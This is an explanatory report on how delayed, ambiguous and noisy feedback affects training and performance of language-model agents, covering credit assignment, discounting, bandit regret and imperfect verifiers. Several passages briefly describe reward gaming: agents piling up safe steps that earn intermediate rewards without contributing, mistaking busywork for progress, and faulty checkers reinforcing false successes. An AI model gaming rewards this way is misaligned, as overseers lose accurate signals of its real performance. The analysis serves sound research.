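# Why autonomous agents falter when feedback is delayed, ambiguous or contested

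## What feedback is and how an AI agent receives it

An AI agent is a computer system that takes many actions toward a goal with little human help. Most agents today run on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that agents are strong at programming and weaker at work that calls for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One proposed explanation for this gap is feedback, which here means any information about how well an action turned out.

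Feedback varies in how soon it arrives, how clearly it reflects the decision, and whether people agree on what counts as a good result. A programmer who changes a line of code and runs the tests sees them pass or fail within seconds. A shopkeeper who raises the price of a coat has to watch sales for a week or two, and if they fall, the cause may be the price or warmer weather. A manager who hires a salesperson looks at the figures some months later, by which time the market has moved, a competitor has closed, and the new hire has inherited a colleague's best customers. When a city council relaxes its limits on building height, the new flats take years to go up, and interest rates and migration also affect rents in the meantime. If housing costs then fall, tenants welcome the change, but many homeowners count it as a loss.

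*Delay* is the time, or the number of actions, between an action and the feedback on it. Feedback is *ambiguous* when it is unclear what it implies about the quality of the work. It is *contested* when people judge the same outcome differently because their aims or standards differ. All three problems affect feedback on the housing policy, but they barely affect feedback on the code change.

Delay, ambiguity and disagreement often occur together, but each can occur alone. An astronomer who predicts the date of a comet's return may wait decades for the result, but it will be clear and undisputed. A poker player learns the result of a hand within a minute but can't tell from it whether they played well or had good cards. If an assistant cuts a report to half its length, two managers can see immediately what was removed and still disagree about the cut, because one wanted brevity and the other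 wanted the detail.

Coding agents can also receive feedback that is immediate but ambiguous. In an experiment in *The Observability Gap* (2026), an agent wrote code that drew a scene, and a person commented after seeing only the finished picture. Even when the person judged the picture accurately, the picture might not show which part of the code, or which step in running it, had caused the failure.

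The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More weeks of sales data would help the shopkeeper, but no amount of rent data will settle the disagreement between the tenants and the homeowners.

### How an agent works and how it learns

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. On its own it cannot open a file or send an email. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a *harness*, which is ordinary code that runs the model in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing. Suppose a user wants a bug fixed. The harness passes the request to the model, which writes a short plan and a command to open a file. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the model's next input. The model writes another command, and the loop continues until the model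 reports that the job is finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

What the model writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside it. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict a vast amount of existing text, then adjust them by *reinforcement learning*, or learning by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training software shifts the weights slightly to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This score is called the *reward*. It is feedback expressed as a number, which training pushes the model to increase.

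A few terms from this field will recur. A *policy*, in the definition that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, is a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language-model agent the state is, roughly, the text so far plus whatever has happened to the files and websites it is working on, and the policy is the model with its current weights. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the first action to the last. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

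return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce.

With the discount factor γ at 0.9, a penalty of 20 counts for 16.2 when it lies two steps ahead and about 7 when it lies ten steps ahead. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) illustrates this with an agent crossing a grid, where a penalty of 20 at the end of the path lowers the return from step 8 far more than the return from the start. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that a smaller γ makes the agent concentrate on immediate rewards. Even at 0.9, a reward fifty steps away keeps only about half a percent of its value. Delay is therefore part of the basic mathematics, and the designer has to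 choose how to treat it.

During training, most language-model agents receive a single reward at the end of each episode. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this kind of training, puts a typical episode at 10 to more than 100 turns, each consisting of a call to the model and a response from its environment. An episode routinely reaches 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. The reward is one number for success or failure, so the training method has to determine which of the many earlier actions caused the result, a problem known as credit assignment.

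### Training with verifiable rewards

Since about 2023, developers have had great success with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a version of this method in which a program does the scoring. As *DéjàQ* (2026) explains, the program may compare the model's answer with a known correct one in mathematics, or run a set of tests in programming. *ReSyn* (2026) describes one round of training. The training software picks a question, and the model generates several candidate solutions. A checking program, called the verifier, gives each solution a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if it isn't. The software then changes the model's weights to make correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely, and moves on to another question.

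Group relative policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm, compares each of a model's attempts at a problem with the average for the group. Suppose a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. If three of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.375, so the passing attempts are 0.625 above it and the failing ones 0.375 below. These differences, usually after some rescaling, set the direction and size of the update. If all eight attempts fail, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from the round, even though the verifier's feedback was correct and immediate.

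Agents may do badly at some kind of work because the scoring is poor, or because the work is so hard that there are no successes to reinforce. These causes can look much the same from the outside, so bad performance alone doesn't show that the feedback was poor.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) attributes strong results in reasoning and code to rewards that are reliable and that the model cannot directly manipulate. These rewards are reliable only to the extent that the tests capture what the user wanted. They also require an answer key or a test suite, and the paper notes that for many tasks exact reference answers are missing or insufficient.

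Some office work can be checked automatically, but some also requires judgment. *Work Agents* (2026) describes one training system that recalculates an edited spreadsheet in Excel and compares the relevant cells with a target version, which gives clear feedback. Other outputs, such as slides, also need judgments about content and presentation, for which developers use human comparisons or written scoring guides. An agent preparing a quarterly report may therefore have been trained with clear feedback on the numbers but fairly vague feedback on the quality of the slides.

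### Feedback in training and feedback on the job

Everything so far concerns *training-time feedback*, which changes the model's weights. *Run-time feedback* is what an agent reads while it is working and can use in its next action, without any change to the weights. The same tests can supply both. A failed test during training lowers the reward and shifts the weights a little, while a failed test at run time gives the agent an error message, and the agent can then try something else. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that the field long concentrated on learning during training, and that learning during use now plays a growing part.

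Poor training-time feedback leaves a skill undeveloped. A model that never received a useful score for setting prices may set them badly even with a live feed of sales figures, because it never learned how to use such figures. Poor run-time feedback leaves a capable agent unable to correct itself, so it delivers work with faults it could have fixed if something had revealed them.

Changing only the run-time feedback, with the weights held fixed, can greatly improve an agent's performance. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026), two small models played 50 text-based games, with at most four model calls per game. After a rejected move, the model received either a raw error message or fuller feedback that gave the location of the failure, the value the checker found there, and a list of the alternatives the checker would accept. The fuller feedback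 raised the success rate by 44 percentage points for one model and 42 for the other.

Most of the gain, though, came from the list of acceptable alternatives. With only the location and the value, the models improved little. A list of acceptable moves is close to a hint, because it narrows the choice as well as reporting on the last attempt. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of specific guidance than for the value of feedback that only reports on the last attempt.

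*Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) compares several models on programming tasks for embedded devices (the small computers inside machines) at four levels of feedback. One mid-sized model succeeded in 4 of 15 runs when it had a single try, and again in 4 of 15 when it had to build its own checks. It succeeded in 8 with only a pass or fail signal, and in 10 with full feedback from the hidden tests. Fifteen runs is a small sample, but the results suggest that the model could often repair its code but was bad at detecting that the code needed repair. A much smaller model failed in all 60 of its runs, whatever feedback it received.

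Without an outside check, an agent has to judge its own progress, and it can mistake busywork for improvement. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) traces this error to missing information. Its control task had five requirements that anyone could confirm by looking at the work, such as the presence of an email field and a text of 40 to 80 words. On this task, the agent's internal judge rejected every round of needless polishing, and the gap between it and an external check disappeared.

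Available feedback also has no effect until an agent seeks it out. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared coding agents and found that those that spent a larger share of their effort on validating their work tended to succeed more often (a correlation of 0.50). But the model appeared to be the main influence on outcomes. Agents with the same model but different harnesses had the same outcome on 85 to 93% of 500 tasks, while most pairs with different models in the same harness had the same outcome on only 60 to 80%. Better models may both check more and code better, in which case the correlation overstates how much checking helps.

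### Long tasks and slow feedback

Task length and feedback delay are different, though people often confuse them. A programmer may spend a week on a coding task but can run the tests every minute. Setting a price takes a moment, but the result takes days. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives a more extreme example. Proposing the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli" takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

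The confusion matters because the best-known measure of agents' progress is based on task length. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR (2026) put the time horizon of the model Claude Opus 4.5 at around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a wide margin of error. This means that the model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about that long, not that it could work alone for that long. Models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designed them to be self-contained and well specified, with clear criteria for success. A rising time horizon on these tasks is good evidence that agents can handle longer work when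 the feedback is good, but weak evidence about how they handle slow or disputed feedback, which the tasks largely leave out.

Outside such tests, longer tasks tend to come with poorer feedback. In *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, one of the researchers behind METR's time-horizon work argues that a one-minute coding job is easy to define and score, whereas an eight-hour job takes a good deal of design taste, and a month-long one probably involves talking to the people who want the result or writing code that others can maintain. An agent that fails at the month-long job might be failing because the job is long or because it is vaguely defined.

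### The claim and its rivals

This report tests the claim that the quality of feedback helps decide where agents succeed. Wei states a much stronger version, which he calls verifier's law: the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily the results can be checked. He lists five properties that make a task trainable. Three are the opposites of the problems above: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, and the check closely tracks the quality of the solution. The other two are that many solutions can be checked at once and that the check can rank them by quality.

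Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have so far solved them. But he also notes that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That weakens his argument, because almost all the evidence comes from verifiable tasks and so can't show that models would have done worse on the others.

Trends over time offer a somewhat better test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, though it also involves writing code that a program can score. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the measure allows only five submissions and no outside tools, an unusual set-up that recent training has not focused on. The measure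 also had little data from before the supposed speed-up. If the set-up is the reason, an automatic score is not enough, and developers also have to train on that kind of task. An agent limited to five submissions also gets little feedback at run time.

Newsroom America's summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review* gives the moderate version of the claim, that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The main rival explanations for agents' difficulty with such work are that it is harder in itself, that models lack specialised know-how, that small errors add up over many steps, that very long runs put models in unfamiliar situations, that models manage time and resources badly, and that they have trained on fewer long tasks. These explanations are not all fully separate from feedback. Developers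 train models on fewer long tasks partly because it is hard to make long tasks that a program can score.

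## How delay hides which action earned the reward

Even when a program can score a long task perfectly, a score that arrives at the end doesn't show which actions helped. Suppose a coding agent takes 60 turns to fix a bug. At turn 4 it reads the error log and finds the faulty function. At turn 20 it deletes a file it needs and spends the next ten turns restoring it. At turn 55 it tidies the layout of its code. The tests pass and the reward is 1. The simplest training method then strengthens all of these actions equally, including the deletion.

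A delay can also be long in calendar time. A shop that changes one price and waits 90 days for the result has only one action to credit, but it can learn from at most four results a year. Better credit assignment would help the coding agent but wouldn't make the shop's results arrive sooner.

### One reward for every action

Most training of agents uses some form of *policy gradient*, a rule for changing the weights so that the expected return rises. Zhang describes the simplest version, called REINFORCE. For one episode with T actions, the update is proportional to

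R × [∇log π(a₁|s₁) + ∇log π(a₂|s₂) + … + ∇log π(a_T|s_T)]

where π(a₁|s₁) is the probability that the policy gave to action a₁ in state s₁, and R is the total reward for the episode. Each ∇log π term is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. The training software averages these updates over many episodes. R multiplies every term, so every action gets the same credit.

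A common refinement credits each action only with the rewards that come after it, since an action cannot affect the past. This makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end, because that reward comes after every action.

In practice, the software subtracts a baseline from R, so actions in attempts that score below the baseline become less likely. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the baseline is the group's average score, and every token in an attempt gets the same credit. If an agent makes one fatal tool call at turn 3 and then acts sensibly for dozens of turns, the sensible actions get the same penalty as the mistake.

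This method can still work, because errors in credit tend to cancel over many episodes. Suppose the agent succeeds in 60% of episodes when it reads the error log and 40% when it doesn't. With a baseline of 0.5, reading the log gets a credit of +0.5 when the episode succeeds and −0.5 when it fails, which averages to +0.1. Tidying the layout has no effect on success, so its average credit is zero. But each individual credit is +0.5 or −0.5, so the software needs many episodes to detect an average of 0.1.

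A simple model shows how the number of episodes grows with the length of the task. Suppose each of T steps adds independent noise with variance σ² to the return, and one particular action raises the return by δ. The variance of the return is then Tσ². To measure the action's effect, compare the average return of n episodes that include it with the average of n episodes that don't. The standard error of the difference is √(2Tσ²/n). For δ to be twice the standard error,

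n = 8Tσ²/δ²

If σ and δ are both 1, a 10-step task needs 80 episodes of each kind and a 100-step task needs 800. If the action's effect is half as large, the 100-step task needs 3,200.

Real tasks don't follow this formula exactly. Zhang cautions that no universal multiplier links task length to the noise in the update, which also depends on the baseline and on how the actions vary together. A pass-or-fail reward has a variance of at most 0.25 however long the task is. But δ is usually smaller in a longer task, because each action tends to have less effect on the chance of success. By the same calculation, an action that raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% takes about 200 episodes of each kind to detect, and one that raises it from 50% to 51% takes about 20,000.

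Some long tasks depend mostly on a few decisions, such as which tool to use. These decisions have large effects that are fairly easy to detect, but the other actions receive large random credits that have little to do with their quality. One team training agents this way observed that they settled into repeating the same safe actions, which it called an "echo trap". Zhang treats this as evidence of one way training can fail, not as a general law.

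### What discounting does to early actions

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of its value. A decisive choice at the start of a 500-step task therefore gets less than 1% of the credit that the last step gets.

When rewards arrive throughout an episode, discounting helps by filtering out some of the noise from distant events that have little to do with the action being credited. When the only reward comes at the end, discounting shrinks the signal and the noise for an early action by the same proportion, so the software learns very little about whether that action helped or hurt. Discounting also gives late actions more credit whether or not they mattered. A discount factor of 0.999 would preserve about 61% of the reward over 500 steps, but the credit would again be nearly equal for every action.

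### What slow feedback costs in calendar time

Training is sequential because the agent collects each new set of results with the policy produced by the previous update. If every update has to wait for its own feedback, 1,000 updates take about 17 hours when feedback takes one minute to arrive and about 246 years when it takes 90 days.

Running many copies of the agent at once reduces noise. If 10,000 copies each try a pricing policy in a different shop, the average result is 100 times more precise than the result from one shop, but it still takes 90 days to arrive. The agent needs that result to choose its next experiment, such as trying small discounts if deep ones lost money.

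Developers can use the extra precision to make fewer, larger updates, but the policy gradient describes the effect of small changes to the current policy and becomes unreliable for large ones. GRPO and similar methods therefore limit the size of each update.

Another option is to start a new set of trials every day without waiting for the old ones to finish. After the first 90 days, results arrive daily, and 1,000 updates take about three years. But each update then uses results from a policy that is about 90 updates old. Ordinary training already has a mild version of this problem, because software often collects new attempts while it is still processing earlier ones. How much the stale results matter depends on how fast the policy and the world are changing.

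### When delay is cheap and when it is expensive

The clearest mathematical results on this question concern a simpler problem, the *multi-armed bandit*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a payoff. The learner's *regret* is the total it would have earned by always choosing the best single option, minus what it actually earned. In a *stochastic* bandit, each option's payoffs come from a fixed probability distribution, while in an *adversarial* bandit they can follow any pattern, as if an opponent had chosen them.

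Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that delay adds a fixed amount to regret in the stochastic case but multiplies it in the adversarial case.

In the stochastic case, old results are as informative as new ones. One algorithm stores each result in a queue for the option that produced it. A learner designed for immediate feedback runs inside the algorithm and selects one option at a time. If the queue holds a result for that option, the learner uses it at once. If not, the algorithm keeps choosing that option until a result arrives. The extra regret comes only from these repeated choices, and their number depends on how many results are outstanding at once. With two options whose average payoffs differ by 0.1, and results that take 90 rounds to arrive, the delay adds at most 0.1 × 90 = 9 to the expected regret, however many rounds are played.

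In the adversarial case the order of the results matters, so the queue doesn't work. The paper's alternative is to run several copies of the learner, each of which waits for its own result before choosing again. With a delay of 99 rounds, 100 copies take turns. Each copy gets its result before its next turn, but it learns from only one round in a hundred. For a typical learner, whose regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, this makes the guaranteed limit on total regret √100 = 10 times as large. The copies share a fixed number of rounds, whereas each of the 10,000 pricing agents brought in extra data.

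Joulani and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't prove the multiplication was unavoidable for bandits. They could prove this only for problems where the learner also sees what rewards the other options would have given. With K options, T rounds and a constant delay of d rounds, the earlier limit on regret for bandits was roughly √(dKT), leaving out constants and logarithms. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) recounts how researchers later reduced this to roughly √(KT) + √(dT). With 10 options, 10,000 rounds and a delay of 90 rounds, the limit falls from about 3,000 to about 1,265.

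In an adversarial bandit, delay therefore also adds a term to the regret, but this term keeps growing. In the example, it is about 950 after 10,000 rounds and about 9,500 after a million. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) describes the contrast in these terms and gives one algorithm that comes close to the best possible regret in both settings, without needing advance information about which one applies. The algorithm starts by treating the world as stable and occasionally retries options that it has rejected. If their payoffs have changed more than chance would explain, it switches to a method built for the adversarial case.

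A shop in a steady market can therefore tolerate slow feedback if it makes enough decisions, while a shop whose competitors respond to its prices keeps losing money because of the delay. Even in a steady market, the fixed loss can be large. A firm that hires one person a month and judges each hire after two years makes 24 hires before it can judge the first one, and may not make enough later hires to make up for the loss.

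These theorems also leave out credit assignment. They assume that every result is labeled with the decision that produced it, and that one decision doesn't affect the options available later. Neither assumption holds for an agent working on a long task.

### Estimating progress before the end

*Temporal-difference learning* is the classic way to give an action credit before the final result arrives. The software trains a second model, called a critic, to estimate the value V(s) of each state, meaning the return that the agent can expect from there. After each action it compares the estimate for the old state s with the reward r plus the estimate for the new state s′, and adjusts the old estimate:

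V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where α is a small number that sets the speed of learning and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the critic gives the coding agent a 40% chance of success before it reads the error log and 70% afterwards. With no discounting and no immediate reward, the term in brackets is 0.3. This is the credit for reading the log. If α is 0.1, the critic also raises its estimate for the earlier state from 0.40 to 0.43.

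If the critic were always right, it would remove most of the noise, because judging one action would involve the randomness of one step, with variance σ², instead of the whole episode's Tσ². But the critic starts out untrained and learns from the same kind of data as the agent. If the first few successful attempts happened to involve many edits, it may rate any heavily edited program too highly. The agent then gets credit for making edits, and the critic's overestimate spreads to the earlier states that led there. This error is called *bias*, and unlike noise, it doesn't average out when the agent collects more episodes under the same faulty critic.

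Developers can compromise by using *generalised advantage estimation*, which combines the critic's estimates over many steps according to a setting λ between 0 and 1. When λ is 0, the method relies on the critic's estimate for the next state, which gives low noise but high bias. When λ is 1, it relies on the rewards actually received until the end of the episode, which gives high noise but low bias. Zhang notes that critics for language models are hard to train, because they must read thousands of tokens and return a reliable number, and that this is one reason methods without a critic, such as GRPO, are popular.

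RUDDER, a method from 2019, moves the final reward back to the steps that seem to have earned it. At each step, a model predicts the final return from the episode so far, and the step's credit is the change in that prediction. If the predictions run 0.2, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6 and 1.0, the four steps between them get 0, +0.5, −0.1 and +0.4. The credits add up to the total change in the prediction, so the method only redistributes the reward. It can still credit the wrong step. If nobody can tell that a repair worked until the agent runs the tests, the prediction jumps when the tests pass, and running the tests gets credit that belongs to the repair.

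A *process reward model* scores each step directly. To train one for mathematics, developers often take a partial solution, have a language model finish it several times, and label the latest step by how many of the continuations reach the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after one step but only one of eight succeeds after the next, the second step was probably a mistake.

Sampling is much harder for agents. To try a different continuation from turn 30, the software must restore the files, websites and databases to their state at turn 30, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed. It is also hard to judge a step by looking at it, since the value of a search query, for example, depends on what the search returns. AgentPRM avoids the extra continuations by training its process reward model with temporal-difference learning. According to Zhang, its developers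 reported that it needed an eighth as many samples. When the result takes 90 days, more computing power doesn't help with sampling, because every continuation has to wait for its own result.

If training adds up the scores for intermediate steps, a model can also earn a high total by producing many safe steps that contribute nothing. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had to guard against a similar problem in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*. Their agent writes a short assessment of its progress before each action, and the software converts the assessment into a reward of +0.1, 0 or −0.1. Success at the task is typically worth 1. If all these rewards were simply added, a failed attempt with 30 positive assessments would earn 3, while a successful one with five would earn 1.5.

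The researchers gave these self-assessments no weight for the first 40 training steps, when the agent's judgment was poor, then phased them in and later out so that the real reward would decide the final policy. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate on simulated household tasks rose from 86.7% under plain GRPO to 96.9%. Nearly half of that gain appeared when the agent wrote the assessments but earned no reward for them, so better credit assignment explains only part of it.

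### Three methods from 2026

Recent methods try to assign credit to individual steps without training a separate critic. Many build on GiGPO, a 2025 method that finds situations that several attempts at the same task reached. If four attempts reach a closed fridge, and the two that open it succeed while the two that walk away fail, GiGPO credits opening the fridge.

**HCAPO.** *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own model to look back at a finished attempt. The software adds the successful outcome to the model's input and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action. It divides each probability by the average for the attempt. If three actions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the ratios are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The software caps extreme ratios, multiplies each by the discounted final reward, and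 adds the rescaled result to the ordinary GRPO credit. It discards negative adjustments in successful attempts, so a low hindsight score can't penalize an action that was part of a success. The extra pass takes only about 8% of training time because the model only scores existing text.

Zhang points out that hindsight doesn't separate luck from skill. If an agent guesses a file name and happens to be right, a model that is given the outcome will rate the guess as a sensible choice.

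*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (GACA, 2026) mixes credit for the whole episode with credit for single steps. Whole-episode credit is crude, but step-level credit can be noisy because it compares steps taken in the same situation, which few attempts may reach. GACA gives step-level credit more weight when the agent's response was improbable, on the reasoning that such a response often marks a point where the agent could have acted differently. It measures how improbable the response was according to the agent's own model, then divides by the average for that attempt to get a number c. The share of step-level credit is 0.5 + 0.25c, up to a maximum of 1, so a response of average improbability gets 75% step-level credit and one twice as improbable gets 100%. In a test that sampled new responses at points with high c, two responses led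 to different actions 18% of the time, compared with 10% at points with lower c.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) builds on the summaries that many long-running agents already have to write when the record of their work grows too long for the model to read. It makes the agent cite the earlier turns that mattered most. After a group of attempts has finished, the software compares the citations. In successful attempts, it gives extra credit to cited turns, and more still when several successes and no failures cite a similar turn. If both successes and failures cite a similar turn, the extra credit disappears. If several failures and no successes cite one, the penalty for that turn can increase.

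The table gives success rates in percent. In ALFWorld, agents carry out household tasks described in text, and in WebShop they make purchases in a simulated online store. In BrowseComp-Plus, they answer difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of documents, and in GAIA they answer research questions that require web browsing and other tools.

| Method | Benchmark | Model size (billions of weights) | GRPO | Best other method listed | New method |
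|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | ALFWorld | 7 | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| HCAPO | WebShop | 7 | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| GACA | ALFWorld | 7 | 77.6 | 96.0 | 98.2 |
| GACA | WebShop | 7 | 66.1 | 79.3 | 83.6 |
| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | 8 | 27.7 | 32.1 | 40.6 |
| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | 32 | 33.3 | 41.4 | 47.0 |
| Self-Credit | GAIA | about 4 | 34.3 | 32.0 | 39.2 |

The gains over GRPO are large, but the comparisons vary in quality. HCAPO's lead over GiGPO, the next-best method in its rows, is within the margin of error. The GRPO figures in the HCAPO and GACA rows come from an earlier paper, so differences in training could explain part of the gains in those rows.

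GACA also reports a controlled comparison on ALFWorld with a smaller model of 1.5 billion weights. GACA succeeded on 96.9% of tasks, compared with a quoted figure of 72.8% for GRPO. In the paper's own set-up, however, training with episode-level credit alone reached 85.9%, so about 13 points of the apparent gain did not come from the new method. Step-level credit alone reached 84.6%, and the best fixed mixture of the two reached 93.1%. Shuffling GACA's improbability scores among the steps of each attempt reduced success to 88.5%, so it matters which steps get which kind of credit.

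This is fairly direct evidence that poor credit assignment holds agents back, because success rose by 11 points when the division of credit changed and the model, tasks and final rewards stayed the same. But the main result comes from a single training run, and the tasks were short household ones on which a small model can get close to a perfect score.

Better credit helps on harder tasks, but the 32-billion-weight model trained with Self-Credit still failed more than half of the BrowseComp-Plus questions. Its lead of 5.6 percentage points over the best other method, averaged over three runs, amounts to only four or five of the test's 83 questions. The remaining failures could be due to the difficulty of the questions, gaps in the model's knowledge or credit that is still imperfect, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

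Badly chosen step-level credit can also do harm. GiGPO did well on the household tasks, but on GAIA it scored 13.3%, below both GRPO and the untrained model's 23.4%. Self-Credit relied heavily on an extra penalty for turns cited only in failed attempts. Without it, the 8-billion-weight model's score fell from 40.6% to 26.5%, slightly below plain GRPO. The model learned to keep searching instead of committing to an answer.

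### What the remedies take for granted

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, found that a single final score becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers score individual steps in both training and evaluation. Chen, Wang and Qu warn that if training and evaluation share a mistaken idea of progress, an agent could appear to improve while getting no better at the task.

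The tasks in this research are also shorter than much real work. Zhang's survey, which covers papers up to July 2026, puts the episodes used to test credit-assignment methods at 5 to 30 turns, while software agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more. Self-Credit, published that October, used somewhat longer episodes, averaging 38 to 39 turns on BrowseComp-Plus. All of these are much shorter than a research project that runs for days.

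HCAPO, GACA and Self-Credit also do little to shorten the wait for each reward, because they divide up a final reward that has already arrived. They might reduce the number of updates an agent needs, but even if better credit assignment cut the 1,000 updates in the earlier example to 100, waiting 90 days for each would still take about 25 years. A critic could in principle supply earlier feedback, much as policy researchers use an early measurement to predict a later one, but somebody must first collect enough final results to train it.

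Above all, these methods assume that the final reward is correct. That assumption is reasonable when a simulator can confirm that the agent put the right object in the right place, or when the question has a known answer. Zhang observes that for a personal assistant or a research agent, the final reward may be uncertain or subjective, or may never arrive, and that credit assignment under those conditions remains largely unsolved. Better credit assignment can even make a wrong reward more damaging. If a faulty test passes a program that still contains the bug, a method like HCAPO will pick out the actions that best explain the false success and strengthen those most.

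## How noisy or mistaken scores mislead a learner

A program that scores an agent's work can pass bad work (a *false positive*) or fail good work (a *false negative*). Some of these errors are *random*, as when network faults wipe out one result in ten regardless of the agent's answer. Others are *systematic*. A checker that rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2" will make the same mistake every time. The task itself can also be ambiguous. If the person who set it never fully stated what they wanted, the score may be correct for the task as written but wrong for the task they intended.

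### Random errors shrink every difference

Suppose an agent's true success rate is p, and the checker passes a fraction a of the failures and fails a fraction b of the successes. The passes come from two sources. Successes that the checker recognises make up p(1 − b) of all attempts, and failures that it lets through make up (1 − p)a. The observed success rate is therefore

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

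If a and b are both 0.2, a true rate of 60% appears as 56% and a true rate of 40% appears as 44%. Every difference shrinks to 0.6 of its true size, so this one falls from 20 points to 12. The number of samples needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so at equal variance the learner needs 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many. Detecting an action that raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% took about 200 episodes of each kind with a perfect checker, and takes about 560 with this one.

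The first term, a, does little harm because it raises the expected score of every attempt equally, and GRPO compares attempts only with one another. The factor 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J, determines whether training helps. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived its effect on GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*. If J is positive, right answers still score higher on average than wrong ones, and the model improves. If J is zero, the score carries no information. If J is negative, as when a checker passes 60% of wrong answers and only 40% of right ones, training makes the model worse.

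In this analysis, as long as J is positive, its size affects how fast the model learns but not how good it eventually becomes. A J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of updates needed, rather than quadrupling it as the sample calculation might suggest, because the derivation assumes that each update averages over enough attempts to remove chance variation.

Real training runs usually stop before the learner reaches its long-run result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports coding experiments by Rad and colleagues at a J of 0.3. The model scored 20.8 with a clean checker, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. False positives therefore lowered the score more than false negatives did at the same J.

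The survey also gives error rates for two real checkers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. If these errors were random, training with the language model would need roughly three times as many samples as training with the rule-based checker.

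Developers who know a and b can reverse the shrinkage by subtracting a from the observed rate and dividing by 1 − a − b. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies this idea to training, estimating the error rates from a small set of examples with known answers. But dividing by 0.6 enlarges the chance variation along with the real difference, so the learner still needs the extra samples. The method also assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, not on how the agent wrote it.

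### How much noise training can tolerate

Several experiments found that noisy scores did little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-weight model on 374 short Python problems. They reversed every test result in a random share of the groups of attempts. With 20% of groups reversed, the model's score on separate problems stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% it reached with clean feedback, though the margin of error allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. With 30% reversed, the score fell by about two points, and at 40% it dropped substantially.

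Reversing every score in a group reverses the update that group produces. If this happens to one group in five, the four correct groups outweigh the reversed one, and the average update keeps 0.6 of its size. Reversing the scores of individual attempts did more harm. When only 10% of attempts, chosen separately, were reversed, the model's best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4%, though this comparison rests on two noisy runs. One likely reason is that GRPO rescales the scores within each group. If eight attempts are all correct, the model should learn nothing from comparing them, but marking one as a fail by mistake creates a large difference between their scores.

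*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that a model still did well when 60% of its training problems were marked against random wrong answers. When 90% were, it did worse than a model trained on a single problem with a correct answer.

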